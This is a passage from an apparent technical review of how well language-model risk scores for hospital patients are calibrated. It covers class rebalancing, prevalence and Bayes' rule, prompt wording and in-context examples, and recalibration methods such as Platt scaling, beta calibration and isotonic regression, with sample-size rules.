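Rebalancing the training data also distorts the risks predicted by conventional clinical models. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of rebalancing methods, describes a study that built 1,566 prediction models from four health databases and tested them on outside data. Rebalancing generally did not raise the AUROC and led to overestimated risks. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) describes simulations in which rebalancing made logistic regression models strongly overestimate the probability of the rarer outcome. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* also cites simulations in which later recalibration could not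 always correct the distortion, so in practice the distortion may not follow the formula exactly.

*TRIAGE* fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on five sets of hospital records, with equal numbers of positive and negative cases in each training batch, then trained it further by reinforcement learning on batches that matched the true ratio of positive to negative cases. In the table, the Brier score of the constant prediction is calculated from the prevalence.

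| Dataset and outcome | Prevalence | ECE, balanced stage | ECE, final | Brier, constant | Brier, balanced stage | Brier, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhysioNet 2012, death | 14.2% | 0.190 | 0.044 | 0.122 | 0.149 | 0.089 |
| PhysioNet 2019, sepsis | 4.03% | 0.149 | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.091 | 0.035 |
| MIMIC-III, death | 13.2% | 0.214 | 0.032 | 0.115 | 0.153 | 0.077 |
| MIMIC-IV, death | 13.4% | 0.174 | 0.035 | 0.116 | 0.142 | 0.080 |
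| eICU, death | 17.6% | 0.172 | 0.038 | 0.145 | 0.156 | 0.102 |

After the balanced stage, the model's mean AUROC was already 0.868, but its Brier score was worse than that of a constant prediction on all five datasets. The final model's mean AUROC was 0.873, so the ranking hardly changed, but the average ECE fell from 0.180 to 0.038.

The paper credits reinforcement learning with the improvement. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of class balance, because the second stage also changed the loss and trained the model on its own reasoning. But balancing alone could explain the size of the balanced stage's calibration errors. If the scores are normally distributed on the log-odds scale, a model with these AUROCs that learned perfectly from balanced data would have an ECE of 0.21 to 0.25. The actual ECEs were between 0.15 and 0.21.

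The diabetes system *DIASENTINEL* shows the same kind of error. Its fine-tuned model overstated average risk by a factor of about three and a half. When its developers fitted a correction to the log-odds, the slope was 1.005 and the shift was −1.569, so the scores were spread correctly but the odds were about 4.8 times too high for every patient. A training sample in which about 24% of patients developed diabetes, compared with 6% in reality, would produce this shift, though other causes could too.

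### Model size

Larger models usually rank cases better, but their raw scores are not reliably better calibrated. In the census study, the tuned Mistral 7B and the far larger tuned Mixtral 8x22B both had an ECE of 0.21 for income, and their AUROCs were 0.83 and 0.85. Cruz et al. found that calibration differed more between model families than between sizes. He et al. found that tuned models had a higher ECE than their base models at every size they tested, from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

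On *ViSTA*'s patients, the largest model was the worst calibrated for both outcomes before training, and the middle one was the best. Larger models ranked patients better only after training on outcomes, with AUROCs for kidney injury of 0.738, 0.744 and 0.750 from the smallest model to the largest. The largest was still the worst calibrated for kidney injury, with corresponding ECEs of 0.047, 0.044 and 0.082.

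## Prevalence, prompt wording and worked examples in the prompt

A patient's risk depends on how common the outcome is as well as on what is in the record. Gao and colleagues note that doctors learn to start with a pre-test probability, their estimate before any results come back, and refine it with each test. A yes/no prompt often omits how common the outcome is, so a language model's scores can be too high or too low overall. The wording of the question and any worked examples can also raise or lower the scores.

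### Bayes' rule on the log-odds scale

Bayes' rule turns the doctor's refinement into a sum:

log-odds of the outcome = log-odds of the prevalence + ln(likelihood ratio).

The likelihood ratio measures the evidence in the record. It is the probability of such a record among patients with the outcome, divided by its probability among patients without it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the example of mammograms, which are positive for 80% of women with breast cancer and 10% of women without it. The likelihood ratio of a positive mammogram is therefore 8. If 1% of the women have cancer, a positive result raises the odds of cancer from 1/99 to 8/99, a risk of about 7%. In a clinic where 10% of the women have cancer, the same result raises the odds from 1/9 to 8/9, a risk of 47%.

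Suppose a language model weighs every record correctly but starts from a prevalence of 50%, when only 16% of the patients die. The log-odds of 50% are 0 and those of 16% are −1.66, so every patient's log-odds are 1.66 too high. Training on balanced data causes the same error, which keeps the ranking of patients intact but makes every score too high. A wrong starting prevalence probably helps explain why Lee and colleagues' MedJev overstated the risk of death in hospital so badly.

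A language model's log-odds may also include a preference for one of the answer words. If that preference is the same for every patient, it has the same effect as a wrong prevalence. The model may also give the evidence too much weight, which pushes the scores towards 0 and 1. A change in the prompt can affect any of these, but it alters the ranking of patients only if it changes the evidence or shifts the log-odds by different amounts for different patients.

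### Four prompts for the same patients

Zhan and colleagues' cancer study shows how much the prompt alone can affect a model's predictions. They were replicating a method, published by Anil and colleagues in 2026, that finds the past patients whose notes most resemble the new patient's and adds their notes and outcomes to the prompt as worked examples. In the original study, this raised the AUROC of a Llama 3 model from 0.742 to 0.813 for patients with glioma, a brain tumour. But the prompt with examples was also worded differently from the prompt without them, and Anil and colleagues had not tested randomly chosen examples. The gain could therefore have come from the wording, the presence of examples or their similarity to the patient.

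Zhan and colleagues separated the three. They divided the patients with each of the eleven cancers into a library, a development set and a test set of 5,666 records in all, with 912 deaths. Qwen3-8B then scored every test patient with several prompts:

- The original wording without examples asked for the patient's 90-day "survival outlook", POSITIVE or NEGATIVE, and did not explain the two words.
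- The matched wording was the text of the prompt with examples, minus the two phrases that referred to them. It explained the two words and listed factors to consider, such as tumour progression and response to treatment.
- Two further prompts used nearly the same text but put five library patients, with their discharge summaries and outcomes, before the new patient. In one the five were the most similar patients, and in the other they were random.

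The figures are averages over the eleven cancers. The last row follows from the number of deaths in each test group.

| Prompt | AUROC | Predicted to die | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording, no examples | 0.828 | 69% | 46.9% | 0.504 |
| Matched wording, no examples | 0.858 | 36% | 75.1% | 0.227 |
| Five random patients | 0.809 | 18% | 82.7% | 0.145 |
| Five similar patients | 0.818 | 18% | 82.8% | 0.144 |
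| Each cancer's own death rate, for everyone | 0.500 | 0% | 83.6% | 0.13 |

Rewording the question cut the share of patients predicted to die from 69% to 36% on the same notes. The AUROC also rose, so the rewording changed how the model ranked patients as well as the overall level of its scores. The word "outlook" in the original prompt may be one reason. A doctor might call the outlook of a patient with pancreatic cancer negative even though most such patients live for more than 90 days, so the model may have answered a different question from whether the patient would die within 90 days.

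Even with the matched wording, the model overstated the risk of death far more for some cancers than for others. In the development set, it predicted death for 86% of patients with pancreatic cancer, but 27% died. For liver cancer, it predicted death for 48%, and 21% died. Its predictions for non-Hodgkin lymphoma and prostate cancer were about 10%, close to the actual death rates of 8% and 9%. Subtracting the same constant from every patient's log-odds would not fix this, because a constant large enough to correct the pancreatic cancer scores would make the lymphoma scores too low.

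Adding examples to the prompt lowered the AUROC. Compared with the same wording without examples, the average loss across cancers, weighted by the precision of each estimate, was 0.034 with similar patients (95% confidence interval 0.024 to 0.045) and 0.043 with random ones (0.032 to 0.054). Random examples did worse than no examples in all eleven cancers. The AUROC was 0.006 higher with similar patients than with random ones, and the interval for this difference (−0.006 to 0.018) was well within the ±0.03 that the researchers had set in advance as equivalent.

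A stronger search method for choosing examples and a larger model each reduced the loss but did not remove it. The examples found by the stronger search lowered the AUROC by 0.019. The AUROC of the larger model, Qwen3-32B, fell by 0.022 with similar examples and by 0.013 with random ones. Zhan and colleagues found no version of the examples that improved the ranking of patients over using the note alone.

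### Why accuracy rose while ranking got worse

Adding examples to the prompt raises accuracy from 75% to 83%, but this alone does not show that examples help, because the gain comes from predicting fewer deaths. The table below shows the results each prompt would give for 1,000 patients with this mix of cancers, of whom 164 die. The counts are calculated from the mean accuracy, the mean share of patients predicted to die and the mean death rate. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, as the researchers report it.

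| Prompt and cut-off | Deaths predicted correctly | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording, 0.5 | 161 | 527 | 0.66 |
| Matched wording, 0.5 | 136 | 221 | 0.75 |
| Five similar patients, 0.5 | 87 | 94 | 0.69 |
| Matched wording, fitted cut-off | 59 | 30 | 0.65 |

The prompt with five similar patients as examples gave 127 fewer false alarms than the matched wording but missed 49 more deaths. Accuracy rose because it counts both kinds of error equally. Never predicting death would have raised it further, and the prompt with similar examples was more accurate than that rule in only three of the eleven cancers.

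The Brier score improved for a related reason. Adding examples lowered many survivors' scores, which had been far too high, and the better calibration outweighed the worse ranking. But 0.144 is still poor, because giving each patient the death rate for their cancer would score about 0.13 without using the notes. Of the prompts compared, only Qwen3-32B's with similar examples beat that baseline, at 0.123. Without examples, Qwen3-32B ranked patients better but had a Brier score of 0.181.

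Zhan and colleagues tested whether changing the cut-off could improve accuracy as much as adding examples. For each cancer, they chose the cut-off that gave the best accuracy on the development set and applied it to the test patients' scores. Accuracy rose to 86.5%, and was higher than with either kind of example in all eleven cancers. Like adding examples, choosing a cut-off requires patients with known outcomes.

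The fitted cut-offs, all 0.998 or higher, also show how far off the scores were. When higher scores mean higher risk, the most accurate cut-off is the score at which half the patients die. A score of 0.998 therefore meant a risk of roughly 50%, so the log-odds there were too high by about 6. A wrong starting prevalence cannot explain that much, because a model that started from 50% would be too high by only 1.0 for pancreatic cancer and 2.7 for breast cancer. Most of the excess must have another cause, such as giving the evidence too much weight or a strong bias towards the word NEGATIVE.

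The high cut-offs also lowered balanced accuracy from 0.75 to 0.65. They predicted death for only 9% of patients and found 59 of the 164 deaths. A cut-off chosen for accuracy suits a doctor who regards a missed death and a false alarm as equally bad. When deciding who should have an early conversation about prognosis, most doctors would accept many false alarms to avoid missing a dying patient. Zhan and colleagues do not recommend these cut-offs for clinical use and say the scores first need calibration on local data.

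### How examples change the answer

To find out how the examples influenced the score, Zhan and colleagues fitted a regression within each cancer:

log-odds with examples = β₀ + β₁ × log-odds without examples + β₂ × deaths among the five examples.

All three quantities are standardised, so a weight of 0.4 means that the expected answer is 0.4 standard deviations higher for a patient one standard deviation higher on that input. If the examples had not changed the model's assessment of the patient, β₁ would be 1 and β₂ would be 0.

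| Examples | Weight of the answer without examples (β₁) | Weight of the number of deaths shown (β₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Five similar patients | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| The same five, outcomes shuffled among them | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Five random patients | 0.78 | 0.17 |

Many deaths among similar patients could be a legitimate sign that the new patient is at greater risk. The number of deaths among five patients drawn at random has nothing to do with the new patient, yet showing more deaths still moved the answer towards death. The weights of 0.43 and 0.17 are not directly comparable, because the number of deaths varies differently in the two settings, but both are clearly above 0.

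Bayes' rule suggests a possible explanation. At a death rate of 16%, five random patients include 0.8 deaths on average, so the examples give the model a rough idea of how common death is, and the share of patients predicted to die falls towards the true rate. But with only five examples, the number of deaths shown varies widely. In 46% of the prompts with random examples, all five patients had survived, while other prompts showed two or three deaths. The starting level of risk therefore varied by chance from one patient to the next, which lowers the AUROC.

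The share of the five similar patients who died, used alone as the risk score, gave an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.86 for the model reading the patient's own note. Giving the weaker signal nearly as much weight as the stronger one could be expected to worsen the ranking. Shuffling the outcomes among the five did no detectable harm, which suggests that the model made little use of which of them had died. This was a weak test, though, because in 48% of cases all five had the same outcome and shuffling changed nothing.

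Prompt length could also explain the loss from similar examples. Adding five full notes lengthened the average prompt from about 2,700 tokens to about 16,000, and language models use long inputs less reliably. When Qwen3-8B first summarised every note, the loss shrank to 0.007. Shorter examples could reduce either problem, so this result doesn't show which explanation is right. The researchers suggest, but did not run, a control in which the prompt is padded to the same length with text that contains no outcomes.

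Two studies with other kinds of input also found that models' answers shifted towards the outcomes shown in the examples. *BiasICL* (2025) showed models a fixed number of medical images as examples and varied how many were positive. The rate at which the models answered "positive" for malignant skin disease or a collapsed lung rose almost linearly with the number of positive examples.

Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.3 Instant to write a probability of death for 435 intensive care patients with bleeding in the brain, 86 of whom died. When the prompt included examples, all of them patients who had died, the share of survivors scored below 0.5 fell from 56% to 38%, while the AUROC changed little, from 0.874 to 0.861. When the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, the share was similar without examples (65%)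 and with them (67%). The researchers gave the model all 435 patients at once, so the other patients in the list may also have affected each score.

Some evidence favours examples. *REACT-LLM* (2025) predicted seven outcomes from hospital records and found that examples often improved ranking, raising the AUROC of Gemini-2-Pro by 0.077 and that of Qwen3-235B by 0.059. In *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, examples retrieved for each patient raised the AUROC of GPT models in all but one combination of model and hospital data. In both studies, conventional models trained on patients' outcomes still ranked patients better. Zhan and colleagues expect examples to help most when they are short and uniform, when both outcomes are common, and when the patient's own record gives little more information than the outcomes of similar patients. In their own study,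 the discharge summaries were long and informative, and most patients survived. The gains in the other two studies are in ranking and don't show that the scores are closer to the patients' risks.

### Corrections that need no outcomes

Researchers outside medicine met the same problem several years earlier. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) reports that GPT-3 favoured answers that appeared often among the examples, answers that appeared near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in its training text. Its remedy, contextual calibration, measures the preference with an input that has no content, such as "N/A" in place of the text, and removes it. *LAMPO* (2024) gives the formula: divide each answer's probability by the probability that the same answer gets for the empty input. For two answers, this amounts to

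corrected log-odds = log-odds for the patient − log-odds for the empty record.

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.80 when the record is "N/A", contextual calibration lowers a patient's score of 0.90 to 0.69. The method requires no labelled patients, but it assumes that an input with no content should give each answer the same probability. In medicine that is usually false. A patient about whom nothing is known has a risk equal to the prevalence, so at a death rate of 16% the empty record should score 0.16, not 0.50. Adding the log-odds of the prevalence, −1.66, to the log-odds of the corrected score would fix this and lower the patient's score to 0.30. The hospital would only have to supply its prevalence. Zhan and colleagues did not test contextual calibration in any form.

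An empty input may also carry meaning. In one task in *Batch Calibration* (2023), the model judged whether one sentence followed from another. When "N/A" replaced both sentences, the two texts were identical, and the model leaned towards answering that one followed from the other. By analogy, an empty patient record contains no abnormal findings, so it might look like a healthy person's. Another approach fills the empty slot with random words. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) gives a reason to take those words from the task itself, which is that the subject matter can favour one answer. For example, the vocabulary of cancer patients' discharge summaries could by itself push a model towards predicting death.

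Batch calibration subtracts the average log-odds of a group of unlabelled cases from each case's log-odds, so it needs no empty input. A patient with average log-odds then scores 0.5, which is reasonable if about half the group has the outcome. If the outcome is rare, about half the patients still score above a 0.5 cut-off, provided the log-odds are spread evenly around their average.

Zhan and colleagues tried a variant that predicted death for every patient whose score was above the average for the same cancer. It still predicted death for 36% of patients. Its accuracy was 74.7%, no better than the 75.1% obtained with a cut-off of 0.5, and in all eleven cancers it was less accurate than prompting with similar examples. The variant averaged the scores rather than their log-odds, so it does not test the original method, but neither version uses any information about how many patients die.

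### Stating the prevalence in the prompt

A simpler idea is to put the prevalence into the prompt. Palacios, Qi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* with Cedar, a system built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that reads a child's records and states a probability in its written answer, so the results are not token probabilities. Cedar predicted seven outcomes for young people with type 2 diabetes. Only 8.9% of them had high blood pressure, but Cedar gave probabilities of 0.60 to 0.72 to patients it wrongly predicted would have it. Its Brier score for that outcome was 0.436, whereas predicting the prevalence for every patient would have scored 0.080.

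The researchers then added two kinds of figures from the training patients to the prompt: how common each outcome was, and how often a patient's state changed, depending on how long it had lasted. The mean Brier score over the seven outcomes fell from 0.233 to 0.153. A constant prediction would have had a Brier score of 0.209, so the model's predictions were worse than a constant before the figures were added and clearly better afterwards. The ECE fell from 0.222 to 0.096. The mean AUROC rose from 0.812 to 0.821, a difference well within chance.

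This is nearly what Bayes' rule predicts for a corrected prior probability, but the new prompt also made Cedar worse at detecting changes in a patient's state. Most patients' states do not change between visits, and with the rates in the prompt Cedar predicted no change for 95% of patients instead of 78%. It detected 31 of the 277 changes that did occur, down from 51, so the researchers decided against using the new prompt. They also added both kinds of figures to the prompt at the same time, so the experiment cannot show the effect of the prevalence alone.

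A model may not use a risk figure in the prompt as Bayes' rule requires. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) asked Qwen3-8B for the risk that an intensive care patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. The prompt included an earlier risk estimate, which they set to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% without changing the patient's measurements. Raising it from 10% to 90% raised the model's new estimate by 26 percentage points on average. If the model had fully used the earlier estimate as its starting point, the increase would have been 80 points for a patient whose measurements gave no evidence either way. In about 30% of cases, the new estimate did not rise consistently with the supplied one. The supplied figure was a previous assessment of the same patient, not a prevalence, and may have been partly based on the same measurements,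 so an effect smaller than 80 points may be right. Even so, a hospital that writes "16% of these patients die" into a prompt cannot assume that the scores will move by the correct amount.

Describing the setting in a prompt can indirectly tell the model how common a disease is. *Influence of prior probability information on large language model performance* tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on published radiology puzzles, which tend to feature unusual diseases. The model named the right diagnosis in 64.9% of cases with no description of the setting, 70.2% when the prompt said that the cases came from a quiz, and 59.9% when it placed them in a primary care clinic. These puzzles have settled answers, unlike predictions of patient risk, but a risk prompt that describes the wrong kind of hospital can mislead the model in the same way.

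### Swapping the answer words

A model's preference for the word "yes" or "no" could easily be mistaken for a wrong prevalence. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) points out that a yes/no answer mixes three things: the judgement, the word used to express it and that word's position in the list of options. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested for a tendency to agree with survey questions and instead found a bias towards "no", whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement.

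There is little clinical evidence on how an option's position affects a model's choice. *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) had a model choose between its own earlier answer, which was wrong, and a physician's correct one. The model kept the wrong answer in 70.7% of trials when it was option A and 68.5% when it was option B, so position hardly mattered. Position mattered a great deal for two of the three models that Warr and colleagues tested on cancer scan reports. Neither study concerned patients' risk. None of Zhan and colleagues' prompts swapped the meanings of POSITIVE and NEGATIVE, so a bias towards the word NEGATIVE could account for some of the excess of predicted deaths in their results.

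Anyone with access to token probabilities can check for a word preference by asking the question both ways. Let *e* be the model's log-odds of death apart from any preference, and *w* its preference for "yes" over "no". Then

"Will this patient die?" gives log-odds of "yes" = e + w,

"Will this patient survive?" gives log-odds of "yes" = −e + w.

Half the difference between the two log-odds is *e*, and half their sum is *w*. If the two-option score for "yes" is 0.60 for the first question and 0.30 for the second, the log-odds are 0.41 and −0.85. Then *e* is 0.63, which corresponds to a score of 0.65 for death, and *w* is −0.22, a slight preference for "no". The calculation assumes that the preference is equally strong in both questions, which a researcher can test by trying other pairs of words. It needs one extra run per patient and no outcome data, but *e* still includes whatever prevalence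 the model started from.

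## Recalibrating with local patient outcomes

Recalibration corrects the scale of the scores without changing the language model or the prompt. A hospital scores patients whose outcomes it already knows, fits a function that maps the scores to observed risks, and applies that function to new patients. More flexible functions can correct more kinds of error but need more patients to fit.

### Shifting and stretching the log-odds

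If scores are right for one population and only the prevalence changes, adding a constant to every patient's log-odds is enough. When the prevalence goes from π₀ to π₁,

new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(π₁ / (1 − π₁)) − ln(π₀ / (1 − π₀)).

Suppose a hospital where 8% of patients die adopts scores calibrated for a hospital where 16% die. The shift in log-odds is −0.78, so a score of 0.30 becomes 0.16. This works only if the records of patients who die look alike in both hospitals, and the records of survivors do too.

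A raw score from a language model has no known starting prevalence, so the hospital can instead choose the shift that makes the average score equal its own death rate. *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality* calls this recalibration-in-the-large. Fitting the shift to individual outcomes gives the same value, because the best-fitting shift depends on how many patients died, not on which ones. A hospital that knows its death rate from administrative records can therefore make this correction without labelling individual patients.

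Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a fitted number T:

corrected log-odds = log-odds / T.

A temperature T above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1. A score of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, so dividing by T leaves it unchanged, and every other score stays on the same side of 0.5. The method therefore suits scores that are too extreme in both directions, but it cannot correct scores that are all too high.

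Platt scaling fits both a shift and a slope:

corrected log-odds = c + b × log-odds.

Setting b = 1 gives a pure shift, and setting c = 0 gives temperature scaling. The table shows the results of applying each method to the 1,000 patients in the earlier example. Of these, 900 score 0.30, of whom 50 die, and 100 score 0.90, of whom 50 die.

| Correction | Score of the 900 | Score of the 100 | Brier score | Net benefit at 10% |
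|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.142 | 0 |
| Temperature scaling, T = 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.98 | 0.112 | 0 |
| Shift of −2.06 | 0.052 | 0.53 | 0.072 | 0.044 |
| Platt scaling, shift −2.04, slope 0.93 | 0.056 | 0.50 | 0.072 | 0.044 |

After Platt scaling, the predicted risk in each group equals the observed death rate. The method fits two numbers and this example has only two different scores, so the match is exact, which would not happen with real data. The shift alone does nearly as well because the slope was already close to 1. With either correction, a doctor with a 10% threshold would treat only the higher-scoring group, which raises the net benefit from 0 to 0.044.

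Temperature scaling fails here because most patients have a score of 0.30, which is too high, and the method can lower it only by making all scores more extreme. This raises the other group's score from 0.90 to 0.98, although only half of that group die. The resulting Brier score is worse than the 0.090 obtained by giving everyone a risk of 0.10.

The AUROC is 0.72 in every row because each function keeps the patients in the same order. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) found a similar result on real data after applying Platt scaling to the probabilities reported by seven models. The calibration error fell for all seven, by factors of 1.3 to 10.9, and no AUROC changed by more than 0.003. The small AUROC changes occurred because the researchers split the cases into parts and corrected each part with a curve fitted on the others, so not all cases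 went through the same curve. A hospital that fits a separate correction for each ward or type of cancer would also change the order of patients across the whole hospital, possibly for the better.

### Curves that bend more

Platt scaling applies the same slope to low and high scores. Beta calibration lets the two ends differ. In the form given by *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026), with s for the raw score and a and b both positive,

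corrected log-odds = a × ln(s) − b × ln(1 − s) + c.

For a score near 0, ln(1 − s) is almost 0, so a controls how low scores spread out. For a score near 1, ln(s) is almost 0, so b controls how high scores spread out. If a and b are equal, the formula reduces to Platt scaling.

According to the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021), the formula for Platt scaling follows from assuming that the scores of each class, here patients with and without the outcome, are normally distributed with the same variance. Beta calibration instead assumes that each class's scores follow a beta distribution, which is confined to the range from 0 to 1. According to the survey, beta calibration can still produce only curves of certain shapes, so a severely miscalibrated model may need a method with no fixed formula.

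Isotonic regression recalibrates scores by assuming only that risk never falls as the score rises. For example, six patients in order of increasing score might have the outcomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, where 0 is survival and 1 is death. The third and fourth values are in the wrong order, so the algorithm replaces both with their average, 0.5. It repeats this step until no value is lower than the one before it. Here one replacement is enough, and the corrected risks are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) describes the result as a form of binning in which the data determine the bin boundaries.

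The example also shows the method's weaknesses. With only six patients, it gives some future patients a 0% risk of death and others a 100% risk. It also gives the third and fourth patients the same risk, so a doctor can no longer rank one above the other. Both problems shrink with thousands of patients.

The results of Platt scaling also depend on whether its input is a raw probability or the log-odds. Platt designed it for classifiers whose scores can be any number, as log-odds can. If the input is a raw probability, scores of 0.0001 and 0.01 are almost the same, although they are 4.6 apart in log-odds, and their corrected risks will be almost identical. Language models often give scores this close to 0 or 1, so using raw probabilities can lose most of the information in them.

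### What recalibration did for MedJev

Lee and colleagues tested recalibration on five yes/no outcomes from the records of a Boston hospital. MedJev's built-in correction divides its log-odds by 1.15 in total and adds no shift. This correction cannot adjust for a hospital's death rate, so the scores still greatly overstated the risk of death in hospital.

The researchers then fitted Platt scaling separately for each outcome on patients outside the test set. For death in hospital, the ECE fell from 0.286 to 0.007 and the AUROC stayed at 0.926 (95% confidence interval 0.881 to 0.960). The table also shows results for Qwen3.5-9B, the general model MedJev is based on, and for XGBoost trained on up to 1,000 labelled patients.

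| Outcome (share of patients) | MedJev AUROC | MedJev ECE, raw | MedJev ECE, recalibrated | Qwen3.5-9B AUROC | Qwen3.5-9B ECE, raw | XGBoost AUROC | XGBoost ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital (2.6%) | 0.926 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.899 | 0.43 | 0.902 | 0.01 |
| Stay longer than 7 days (22.9%) | 0.688 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.664 | 0.35 | 0.719 | 0.06 |
| Readmission within 30 days (20.5%) | 0.671 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.650 | 0.37 | 0.684 | 0.05 |
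| Admission, predicted at triage (37.9%) | 0.745 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.756 | 0.22 | 0.809 | 0.04 |
| Admission, predicted after 2 hours (44.9%) | 0.742 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.769 | 0.14 | 0.824 | 0.04 |

After recalibration, MedJev's scores were about as well calibrated as XGBoost's. Before recalibration, MedJev's scores were closer to the observed frequencies than those of its parent model, Qwen3.5-9B, on every outcome. But the researchers did not recalibrate Qwen3.5-9B, whose errors may be just as easy to correct, so MedJev may not be the better choice after recalibration. Qwen3.5-9B also ranked patients better on both admission outcomes, though only the difference at two hours was larger than chance would explain.

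Recalibration did not help with outcomes that MedJev ranked poorly, such as readmission, where its AUROC was a modest 0.671. A hospital with labelled patients could also use them to train a conventional model. XGBoost matched MedJev's AUROC with about 100 labels for admission at two hours and about 200 for admission at triage. For readmission, conventional models needed about 1,000. For death in hospital, neither XGBoost nor a logistic regression on the words of the record matched MedJev with up to 1,000 labels, so a ready-made model with recalibration looks most attractive for that outcome.

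### Are 50 labelled patients enough?

Lee and colleagues say recalibration needs 50 to 200 labelled patients. With 50, the ECE for death in hospital fell to about 0.03, averaged over ten random draws. With 200, it ranged from 0.014 to 0.064 across the five outcomes. The 0.007 for death is below that range, so it must come from a larger or unusually lucky sample.

An ECE of 0.03 is much lower than 0.286, but a constant prediction can do better for an outcome this rare. Predicting a risk of 0 for every patient gives an ECE of 0.026, and predicting the death rate among the 50 labelled patients would give an average ECE of about 0.018. Unlike a constant, the recalibrated scores still rank patients, but the paper's tables contain no Brier scores for these outcomes, so they don't show whether the probabilities at 50 labels were better than a constant.

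Fifty patients at a prevalence of 2.6% include 1.3 deaths on average. A random sample of 50 has a 27% chance of containing no deaths and a 36% chance of containing exactly one. With no deaths, the best-fitting shift is minus infinity and every patient gets a risk of 0. With one death, the slope depends entirely on that patient's score. If that score is the highest of the 50, the best-fitting curve is a vertical step from a risk of 0 to a risk of 1. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026), a simulation study of conventional patient data, recalibrates models with 100 or 500 local patients and records any sample containing only one kind of outcome as a failure. At the study's lowest prevalence of 3%, about 1 in 20 random samples of 100 patients would have no events.

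The number of events therefore matters more than the number of patients. For a rare outcome, the standard error of a fitted shift is at least 1/√(number of events). Here, 200 patients would include about five deaths, which gives a standard error of at least 0.45, so the corrected odds could easily be too high or too low by a factor of 1.6. With 20 deaths, the factor is 1.25.

*External validation of the Revised Cardiac Risk Index*, the plan for a study of heart complications after surgery, quotes guidance that suggests at least ten events for each fitted number, including the intercept and the slope. Platt scaling fits two numbers, so it would need 20 events, and beta calibration fits three, so it would need 30. For checking the result, *External validation of inpatient neonatal mortality prediction models in high-mortality settings* cites a recommended minimum of 100 patients with the outcome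 and 100 without it. These rules give the following numbers of patients for the MedJev outcomes.

| Outcome | Patients for 20 events | Patients for 100 events |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital (2.6%) | 770 | 3,850 |
| Readmission within 30 days (20.5%) | 100 | 490 |
| Stay longer than 7 days (22.9%) | 90 | 440 |
| Admission, predicted at triage (37.9%) | 50 | 260 |

The claim that 50 to 200 labels are enough is reasonable for common outcomes but not for death in hospital. Even 100 events leave the calibration slope uncertain. *External validation of clinical prediction models* gives an example where 22% of patients have the outcome and the true slope is 0.9. Estimating the slope precisely in that example takes 2,141 patients, of whom 471 have the outcome.

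These are rules of thumb, and the first comes from building models on many patient characteristics. They still suggest that a hospital with few labelled deaths but a reliable death rate should fit only the shift, for which the rate is enough, and leave the slope at 1 until it has more outcomes. Lee and colleagues did not report how well a shift alone would have performed.

### When better calibration led to worse decisions

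Bigan and Dufour recalibrated GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B with samples of 10, 20 or 50 patients whose outcomes were known. The same patients served as worked examples in the prompt. The three outcomes were death within 30 days among patients with sepsis (191 of 1,205), cancer in the lymph nodes of patients with stomach cancer (258 of 462) and one of two subtypes of acute leukaemia (72 of 584). The researchers repeated the experiment with nine different training samples and tested each on 400 other patients.

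When the same patients are used for both purposes, the model can repeat an outcome shown in its prompt, so the researchers scored each training patient with a prompt that showed only the others. A set of ten sepsis patients may include only one death. Leaving that patient out produces a prompt with no deaths, and in such cases the researchers set the score to 0.5.

The raw scores, most of them close to 0 or 1, had very high Brier scores. Platt scaling, isotonic regression and beta calibration all brought the Brier score down to about the level of the best conventional models. But isotonic regression and beta calibration had a clearly higher net benefit than Platt scaling, averaged over thresholds that doctors might plausibly use: 5% to 30% for death from sepsis, 30% to 60% for lymph nodes and 2% to 15% for leukaemia. For stomach cancer and leukaemia, Platt scaling led to worse decisions than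 the uncorrected scores.

Platt scaling squeezed all the scores into a narrow interval, around 0.5 for stomach cancer and lower for the two rarer outcomes. Suppose every stomach cancer patient has a corrected score between 0.45 and 0.55. A surgeon with a threshold of 40% would treat all of them, and one with a threshold of 60% would treat none. At most thresholds, the scores no longer affect which patients are treated. The raw scores were far too extreme, but they fell on the side of the threshold that matched the model's answer, so a surgeon who used them was at least following the model. The narrow interval barely worsens the Brier score, because scores near the prevalence are never very wrong.

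*Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) found the same effect in models that write code and called it "bucket collapse". After Platt scaling, the scores for whether a line of code was correct had a low ECE, but only because nearly all were close to the overall share of correct lines.

Platt scaling probably squeezed the scores, when the closely related beta calibration did not, because of the scale it was fitted on. Beta calibration takes logarithms, so scores of 0.0001 and 0.01 are far apart for it, and isotonic regression uses only the order of the scores. Platt scaling separates those two scores if it is fitted to log-odds but not if it is fitted to the probabilities themselves. Bigan and Dufour do not specify which they used, but fitting to probabilities would produce a narrow interval like theirs. If that is what they did, their result shows a problem with fitting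 Platt scaling to probabilities, and fitting it to log-odds might have worked nearly as well as beta calibration.

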